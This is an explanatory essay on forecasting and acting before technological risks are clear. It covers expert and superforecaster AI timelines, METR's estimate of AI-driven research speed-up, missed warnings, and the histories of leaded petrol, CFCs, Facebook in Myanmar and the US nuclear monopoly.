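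### Forecasts of AI itself

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated the risk of catastrophes up to 2100, argued in teams and revised their answers. The debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

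The institute scored the forecasts that had come due by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and in July 2025 AI systems did so. On that question and three about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to what actually happened, and experts about 25%. But both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air.

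Across all scored questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was not clearly related to how much extinction risk they saw. Short-term accuracy therefore couldn't show which group's forecasts for 2100 were right.

Informed people disagreed just as widely in 2026, although they were answering different questions:

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
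|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
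| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

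Automating AI research is a narrower achievement than the panel's milestone, so a 2027 date for it would not contradict the panel's date of 2050. The forecasts do conflict on broader abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may beat top experts about two decades before the panel's date for beating the 90th percentile, which is an easier standard. The wording accounts for some of the gap, because the panel's milestone covers every occupation and a single profession that is hard to automate could delay it. The panel also answered six months earlier, before the evidence that most influenced the AI Futures Project.

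That evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 5 November they estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. (If speed-ups multiply, 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74, and METR's full range gives anything from 1.2 to 2.4.)

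In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They reasonably concluded that the model had been wrong, but such a large surprise is also a reason to check the measurement. Few people can check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it might help competitors. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which mostly pointed to 2027 or mid-2028. These methods rely on overlapping evidence about Anthropic, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

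The group's earlier forecasts moved a lot too. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, its director, moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence, but three months later they revised their forecasts sharply. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but revisions this large suggest that any one date should have wide error bars.

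Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks much of the sudden revision was overdue, because AI companies had already described how fast their internal work was going.

### From warning to preparation

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that the main challenge may be working out how to use forecasts rather than making them accurate. At Shell, most decision centres did not at first act on Wack's scenarios. Aarhus University's *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, an announcement of Rohrbeck and Kum's study, reports that only one company in 20 changes course in response to what it foresees.

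In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) try to explain why governments miss warnings. They define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so demands a major response. Their main example is R1, an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It shocked policymakers in Washington but not most AI researchers, who had seen the progress in published papers. Officials rarely talked to those researchers and had assumed that competitive AI needed the most advanced chips, which US export controls kept from China. They had not considered that Chinese engineers might write software to get more out of weaker chips.

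Warnings can also fail because leaders are busy with a current crisis, as with the many warnings of a pandemic before covid, or because agencies do not share what they know, as before the attacks of September 2001. Sometimes leaders hear a warning and decide not to heed it, as they did with the Franck Report of 1945, in which scientists accurately predicted a nuclear arms race. Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore want governments to rehearse response plans, draft rules before a technology matures and appoint an official devil's advocate. They also want inquiries to examine both why analysts failed to warn and why leaders failed to prepare.

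The cases support that claim, but they are a biased sample. Almost all are events that happened, and after an event it is easy to find earlier warnings of it. Nobody has counted the equally plausible warnings that came to nothing. One of the paper's examples is the 2002 US intelligence estimate that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, a false warning that leaders acted on. The evidence for devil's advocates is also weak. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that Israeli intelligence has had a contrarian unit for decades, but they include the Hamas attack of October 2023 among their examples of surprises.

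### What became of three American foresight offices

The United States has closed or cut back some of its best-known foresight institutions. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after the office produced some 750 reports in 23 years. The new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and critics complained that the reports arrived too late to help with legislation. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that now does similar work.

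The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared the long-term military strengths of the United States and its rivals. Andrew Marshall ran it for more than forty years. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to disband the office, reassign its staff and draw up a plan to rebuild it around the department's current priorities.

From 1997 to 2021, the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends*, a public report on the next two decades or so, about every four years. The 2017 edition included an imagined "global pandemic of 2023" that sharply reduced travel. COVID-19 came three years earlier than that, but the scenario was close enough to have justified buying masks. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced the end of the group that wrote the report. Her office said that the draft of the next edition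 broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda. The draft is unpublished, so outsiders can't judge that charge.

None of these decisions followed a measurement of how well the office's forecasts matched events. Such offices are easy to close because a government loses little political support by closing them, and any harm from losing a warning appears years later, usually when someone else is in power.

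### Acting before the forecasts are reliable

Good forecasters have proven skill at predicting events up to about a year ahead. At three years, the tournament's participants badly underestimated AI, and at five, Tetlock's experts were close to guessing. A law that takes three years to write and apply therefore has to be started about two years before forecasters can reliably predict the need for it.

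Preparation doesn't always require confidence, though. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 30 if AI overtook top experts before 2028. It is worth paying for if the chance of that is above about 3%. Someone might take the AI Futures Project's estimate as 50%, give the group one chance in ten of being right, and otherwise rule out so early a date. That person would still put the chance at 5%, which is enough to justify the measure. If the measure cost 5 units, the chance would have to be above about 17%, and the same person would need to give the group more than one chance in three of being right. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who disagree by decades about AI can agree on cheap preparations, such as training inspectors or drafting emergency powers, and will keep arguing about expensive ones, such as halting development.

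Mowshowitz adds that plans should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later, a condition many plans fail to meet. A government can meet it by preparing the slow parts of its response now and starting the costly parts only when a measurement, such as how much AI is speeding up AI research, reaches a set level. This trigger could work even if every long-range forecast turned out to be wrong. But someone outside the AI company has to be able to check the measurement, and Mother Jones notes that access for evaluators such as METR still depends on what each company allows.

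## What happens when a technology spreads before the rules arrive?

Experts warned early and accurately about leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and aerosols), and Facebook in Myanmar. The United States limited lead in petrol on health grounds 51 years after the first warning. It banned CFCs in most aerosols four years after the warning about them, and an international treaty followed nine years later. No outside regulator ever took charge of Facebook in Myanmar, and the company made its main changes after the worst violence.

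### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked General Motors whether it had considered this. According to Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had, although it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

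General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners set up to sell the additive, could approve the reports before publication. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within about a week. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau published its finding that the public was in no danger. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

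The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol for 20 May 1925. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* records that, a month earlier, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Collingridge described the same dilemma 55 years later. At the conference, the companies and their critics disagreed over whether the companies should have to show that the fuel was safe or the critics that it was dangerous. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God". The meeting lasted less than seven hours and hardly touched on alternatives, but Ethyl agreed to stop sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

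The pause was only as useful as the research done during it. Howell, Chesley and colleagues, who had been asked to report by 1 January if possible, examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. Their *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (1926) found no good grounds for a ban on leaded petrol, provided that the government regulated the fuel properly. If leaded petrol had seriously poisoned one person in 1,000, or about 115,000 Americans, the chance of finding no such case among 252 people would still have been about 78% (0.999^252).

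The committee knew its study was weak. It warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service never continued it, and for the next forty years industry paid for all the studies of the additive.

The leading researcher on leaded petrol was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory in Cincinnati started with $130,000 from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. Kehoe found lead in workers who handled the additive and in colleagues who did not, and concluded that lead was natural and harmless at such levels. When critics pointed out that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested farmers outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. But their food and utensils also contained lead, so he had no unexposed group for comparison. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered rival fuel companies to stop criticising leaded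 petrol, which it called entirely safe.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, overturned Kehoe's argument in 1965. Lead kept contaminating his samples, so he had learned to measure it under unusually clean conditions. He and his colleagues used Greenland ice, ancient mummies and deep-sea fish to estimate that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Typical levels were therefore far above natural ones. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publication so that others could refute it. Patterson, who had turned down research money from Ethyl, lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

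In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth had lower IQs. Needleman took part in the history he and Gee recount, and he criticizes his opponents harshly. But a later analysis that pooled seven studies supports his result, finding a loss of about six IQ points as blood lead rose from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre.

By 1979 the United States had already begun to remove lead from petrol, partly because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, sold Ethyl in 1962 and announced in 1970 that it would fit converters to meet a new clean air law, so it now needed unleaded petrol. Officials also wanted a limit based on health, in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe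 drafting the limit that the Environmental Protection Agency issued in December 1973. Manufacturers persuaded a court to strike it down, but lost on appeal in 1976. The US phase-out ended in 1995. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, and Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme's statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

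The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* notes that US authorities now recommend intervention at 3.5. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or roughly 2.6 each. UNEP credits the worldwide ban with preventing 1.2 million early deaths a year and saving $2.45 trillion. East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* reports that the dollar figure comes from a single 2010 study. That figure is much less certain than the fall in blood lead, which doctors measured directly.

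A ban on leaded petrol in 1925 would also have had drawbacks, but probably modest ones. Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend containing 30% alcohol, and the navy found in 1933 that a 20% blend performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol. Midgley estimated that making alcohol from farm waste cost $2 a gallon, which was far too much. But by the late 1930s an alcohol blend sold for the same price as leaded petrol, though it cost dealers an extra penny to handle.

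### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also invented CFCs, which seemed a great improvement on earlier refrigerants because they were neither flammable nor toxic. Releases of the two main types grew from almost nothing in the 1950s to more than 700,000 tonnes a year in the early 1970s, according to *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, by the US atmospheric agency NOAA. In 1972 DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss what became of the gases. Scientists were then using them to trace the movement of air, and most thought they were harmless.

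In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, explained why CFCs might be dangerous. The gases are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

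Molina and Rowland had a theory but no measurements of ozone loss. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979, according to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Aerosol makers could switch cheaply to other gases or to pumps. But the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foams and industrial cleaning kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production had returned to its 1974 level.

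In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted. In September 1986 DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs, for commercial as well as scientific reasons. Environmentalists were suing to make the United States regulate CFCs, and American producers did not want to face rules that their European rivals escaped. DuPont also hoped to sell substitutes, but these would cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

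In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. The following March, three senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise. The chairman replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would phase out production. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out.

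When governments signed the treaty, no good replacement for the main refrigerants was on the market, although this success is usually attributed to industry having substitutes. DuPont had dropped its search for one around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely. Substitutes made a full phase-out affordable, but they were developed largely because companies expected rules. Leaded petrol harmed people even though it had a workable substitute from the start.

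When an industry is concentrated, rules are easier to enforce, but opposition to them is also easier to organise. About twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could count what left the factories without inspecting every refrigerator. Even fewer companies made the lead additive, and Ethyl used its position to refuse to supply wholesalers who cut prices or handled alcohol blends.

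Clear measurement mattered most for the later steps. The aerosol ban came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol two weeks before scientists announced that research flights had tied the hole to chlorine. Measurements explain much of the later move from halving CFCs to phasing them out. The treaty also let members tighten the limits as evidence came in, without negotiating a new agreement each time.

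The biggest difference from leaded petrol is that no company controlled the evidence. Universities and public agencies in several countries measured ozone and CFCs themselves, so DuPont could dispute their findings but not prevent them. Luck also helped, and Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited it more than good judgement. Bromine destroys ozone even more effectively than chlorine, so if the industry had used bromine in its refrigerants instead, the damage would have come before anyone was looking for it.

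The 13-year delay between warning and treaty still caused harm. The world released about 700,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in that time, or some 9 million tonnes in total, and some of these gases last for more than a century. UN scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around 2066. Even so, the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a UNEP estimate that action from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

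### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2011 about one person in a hundred in Myanmar used the internet, and a SIM card cost over $200. The government then let in two foreign phone companies, and in 2014 SIM cards went on sale for about $1.50. By 2018 an estimated 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Many of these users knew little of the internet beyond Facebook.

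Researchers and activists began warning Facebook in 2013 that people in Myanmar were using it to incite violence against Muslims, especially the Rohingya minority. In 2015, the entrepreneur David Madden told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform risked playing the part radio had played in the Rwandan genocide, according to a 2018 Reuters investigation. Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014 and two in early 2015. Software could not make up for the shortage of reviewers, partly because most phones in Myanmar encoded Burmese text in a non-standard way. Facebook's translation tool rendered one call to kill Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

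In July 2014 a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook and set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Wired later reported that an intermediary tried and failed to reach the company on the government's behalf, so officials blocked Facebook in the city. The company then got in touch to ask why people couldn't use the site.

From August 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, killing thousands. A year later, a UN fact-finding mission reported that senior generals should face investigation for genocide. It called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hatred and the company's response slow and ineffective. The day the report came out, Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief and 19 other people and organisations. By then about 60 people were reviewing Burmese posts for the company through a contractor, roughly one for every 330,000 users.

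Facebook paid the consultancy BSR to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR worked on its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from May to September 2018 and kept editorial control. Alex Warofka, a manager at Facebook, accepted BSR's conclusion that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence (Warofka (2018), in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*). *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), published on the law blog Opinio Juris, called the assessment anodyne and disputed press reports that it amounted to a confession.

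It is hard to say how much of the violence Facebook caused. Mobs had already driven well over 100,000 people from their homes in western Myanmar in 2012, when few were online, and the army could have carried out its campaign without social media. Only the company could see how far each post had spread and who had read it. In a later update to its statement on the assessment, Facebook (2018) said it was giving UN investigators data it had preserved.

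Faster legislation would not have solved this problem. Myanmar passed a telecommunications law in 2013, and the authorities used it to prosecute their critics for defamation. The army was also running hidden Facebook pages, so only Facebook had both the power to act and a reason to. It could have hired Burmese speakers before it had millions of users in Myanmar. Employing 500 of them at $20,000 a year each would have cost $10 million a year, or about 0.06% of the company's 2017 profit.

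### Why control came late

In each case, critics had to prove harm before anyone with power would act. The maker of a product therefore benefits when nobody researches its harms. Officials can also set the standard of proof so high that ordinary evidence fails to meet it. In the 1980s the British government asked its medical advisers whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children "obvious harm", rather than asking for the lowest level at which any harm appeared. By contrast, the American court that upheld the lead limit in 1976 ruled that regulators could act before harm occurred. Requiring makers to prove their products safe has the drawback of delaying harmless products as well.

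Investment then gave people a reason to resist new rules. Germany cut the lead in petrol to 0.15 grams a litre in 1976. Britain did not decide to do so until 1981, and Nigel Haigh, a contributor to Needleman and Gee, thinks this may be because Britain had Europe's largest factory for lead additives. Needleman also recalls a DuPont employee telling him that the company would not spend $100 million on finding a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. This is an opponent's memory of a conversation over dinner and wine, but it is consistent with DuPont's behaviour over CFCs. Resistance weakened in both industries when a large company stood to gain from the new rule, General Motors through its catalytic converters and DuPont through its CFC substitutes.

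The people who profited also bore little of the harm, and much of it came later. Suppose an additive earns its maker $1 now and does $20 of damage in forty years. At 5% interest, that damage equals a loss of $2.84 today, so society should refuse the additive. But if the maker expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own loss is 28 cents, and it will go ahead. In Myanmar the harm was immediate but fell on a persecuted minority with no influence over a Californian company. CFCs were unusual because they put voters in the countries that made them at risk of skin cancer.

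The time available to respond may also be shrinking. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* argues that since 2001 people have adopted technologies faster while policy has responded more slowly. These cases fit the claim about faster adoption. Leaded petrol took about 14 years to reach 70% of the American market, while Facebook reached 40% of Myanmar's population about four years after cheap SIM cards arrived.

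### Are these cases picked with hindsight?

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, has produced the best-known collection of histories of early warnings. The first volume, with 14 case studies, appeared in 2001, and the second, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2013. In almost every historical case, people ignored a warning that proved right, so the collection has the same bias as Langan Riekhof and Lin's examples of missed warnings. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors of the first volume asked each author when the first credible scientific warning had appeared, but by then most of the authors knew the outcome.

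The editors saw part of this problem and asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for false alarms themselves. They describe in the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* how they collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected danger did not exist.

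Of the 88 supposed false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed, only four were confirmed as false alarms: a maize disease that did not return in force, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, and the reluctance to allow irradiated food. About a third were real dangers, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. In the rest, regulators had not acted, had been weighing one risk against another, or had been concerned about other dangers as well. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

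Hansen and Tickner's search shows that critics' lists of regulatory blunders are unreliable, but it doesn't show that blunders are rare. They counted every unsettled case against the critics. If half of those cases proved harmless and regulators had acted on them, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 19. The lists are also a poor sample. Researchers often study a product less once a government has banned it, so nobody finds out that it was safe, whereas a missed warning leaves victims. Hansen and Tickner suggest that people can quickly catch excessive regulation, but in two of their own four cases, the United States took about 15 years to start approving irradiated foods again and 23 years to drop the saccharin warning.

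Mobile phones make a fairer test, because the Agency chose that case before anyone knew the answer. It warned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 that phones might cause brain cancer, and gave the subject a chapter in the second volume. In a 2024 review for the World Health Organization, Karipidis and colleagues found no link, even among people who had used phones for ten years or more. The warning looks mistaken, but it would hardly appear in Hansen and Tickner's count, because few governments did more than advise people to limit their use. To learn how often such warnings are right, someone would have to list them as they appear and follow every one.

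## How did the United States use its lead in nuclear weapons?

The United States was about four years ahead of the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb, three with the hydrogen bomb and five with missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads. It never used these leads to attack the Soviet Union. But it built all three weapons, and each time the Soviet Union caught up before the two governments could agree on limits.

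### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the atomic bomb project's Chicago laboratory finished a secret memorandum for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Their chairman, James Franck, was a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that a nuclear arms race would be under way by the morning after the United States first revealed the bomb. It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

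Secrecy would not stop this, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic science by 1940. Buying up uranium would not stop it either, since a country covering a fifth of the world's land almost certainly had some. Even a much larger stockpile would not make America safe, because a weaker rival might strike first out of fear. Without an international agreement, the only protection the scientists could think of was to scatter America's cities and factories.

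The Franck Report of June 1945 predicted the pace of Soviet progress well. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years later, in August 1949, and its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, when it still had only about 200 warheads to America's 3,000. The report underestimated how powerful the first bombs would be. It suggested that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be possible in ten years, but the one tested in New Mexico the following month was already about that powerful. The United States never scattered its cities to protect them, and no country has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945. Either the fear of retaliation has prevented attacks better than the scientists expected, or the world has been lucky.

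The Franck Report argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan whether or not an agreement to prevent nuclear war was possible. If it was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed. America should instead demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the allied nations in a desert or on a barren island, and use it on Japan only if those nations and the American public approved. If an agreement was not possible, America should reveal nothing for as long as it could, because even a demonstration would tell rivals that the bomb worked. It could use the extra years to build a large stockpile. But the report said delay would be a mistake if the public would not pay for further work without a demonstration.

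They had little chance of persuading anyone. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), when Franck brought the memorandum to Washington, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note objecting that the scientists had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. The museum doubts that Stimson ever saw the memorandum, but von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima*, write that Stimson responded by asking four senior scientists for their opinion.

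Those four, who included Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, whereas Franck's group wanted to show the bomb to allies to prepare for peace. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, could think of no demonstration likely to bring about surrender and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and to invite suggestions for cooperation. According to a US government history published by OSTI, the Interim Committee reduced this to a mention of a new weapon at the Potsdam conference.

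A demonstration might not have achieved either aim. Von Hippel and Yoshida calculate that the light from an explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak in about eight seconds, and the explosion would have left no lasting evidence. An explosion over a forest near the city would have left a circle of burnt trees three kilometres across. They think the forest explosion might have influenced Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of distant Hiroshima, but they doubt it would have stopped Stalin from building a bomb.

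Army censors removed passages from the Franck Report before it was published in May 1946. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) deciphers one of them, a warning that surprise use of the bomb "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". The censors also removed the argument that surprise use could ruin the chances of an international agreement. Neither passage contained a technical secret, and officials were trying to design such an agreement at the time.

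### The plan for international control

In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. They did not think inspection alone would work, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make fuel for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, the authority would own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any government that ran one would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and plants on their own territory.

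Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept the authority but added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power could use its veto to escape them. America would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. In December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. United Nations records show that the commission's permanent members were still holding consultations in October 1949.

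The plan may have failed because it was unfair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Soviet leaders would have had to open their mines and laboratories while America still had bombs, and Americans would still have known how to make more after giving those up.

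Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in a book summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, put more weight on the leaders. They argue that Stalin believed America meant to use the bomb against him, and that he would have built his own whatever it took. Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation, but it became politically impossible, especially after the public learned of Soviet atomic spies. Other historians also point to excessive secrecy and disputes over sovereignty. Some American scientists blamed their own government's inflexibility. A local committee quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) complained that the US delegation was presenting its terms as take-it-or-leave-it.

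If Stalin would have built a bomb under any agreement, Baruch's changes made no difference. The Soviet programme was already under way when Baruch spoke, but this does not show that Stalin would have built a bomb regardless, because a government that hoped for a deal would also have kept working until it got one. The United States also kept building bombs. It made seven more in 1946 and exploded two at Bikini Atoll less than two months after Baruch's speech. It could have paused production during the talks to see whether the Soviet Union would respond, but it did not. The offer would have restrained the United States only if the Soviet Union had accepted it.

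### The years of monopoly

America's monopoly lasted from its first test, on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet one, on 29 August 1949, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* gives the size of the American stockpile:

| Year | Warheads | Total explosive power (millions of tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
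| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States could not have destroyed the Soviet Union. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a history of the military balance, reports that only 30 to 35 bombers could carry atomic bombs before mid-1948, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. Crews could then prepare only two bombs a day, so 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack in late 1948, no crew hit the target, and half the simulated bombs landed more than three kilometres away.

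The Soviet army could also have taken revenge on Western Europe. It had about 175 divisions, while the Western countries could gather roughly ten. American officials estimated in 1948 that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months. An atomic attack might not have stopped them. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) reports that a 1949 military study calculated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might strengthen the people's will to fight. America therefore lacked a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

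Still, some officials wanted to strike first. In 1947 a board that had studied the Bikini tests recommended that America redefine aggression so that it could attack before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the proposal to Truman and marked the passages for his attention, but he did not adopt it. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that America should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon after, General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

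The shortage of bombs explains much of America's restraint in 1946 but much less of it in 1950. By then America had nearly 300 warheads and some bombers that could reach the Soviet Union from American bases, while the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs. If only weakness had held the American government back, it should have become more interested in attacking as its advantage grew. Instead, it punished a general for suggesting an attack. Gentile attributes the rejection of preventive war partly to a belief that America should never strike first. Truman later wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace", but by then he had reason to present himself as a man of principle.

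How much of America's inaction was restraint depends on the reason for it. America gave up nothing by not starting a war it had too few bombs to win, so to that extent its inaction was not restraint. Holding back out of fear for Western Europe was restraint in the broad sense that includes self-interested caution. Holding back because of moral objections and the political consequences of starting a war was more clearly restraint, because those reasons applied even when an attack might have succeeded. All three reasons probably mattered, and the moral and political ones mattered most towards the end of the monopoly. The monopoly is therefore weak evidence about how a country would behave if it could defeat every rival at little risk to itself.

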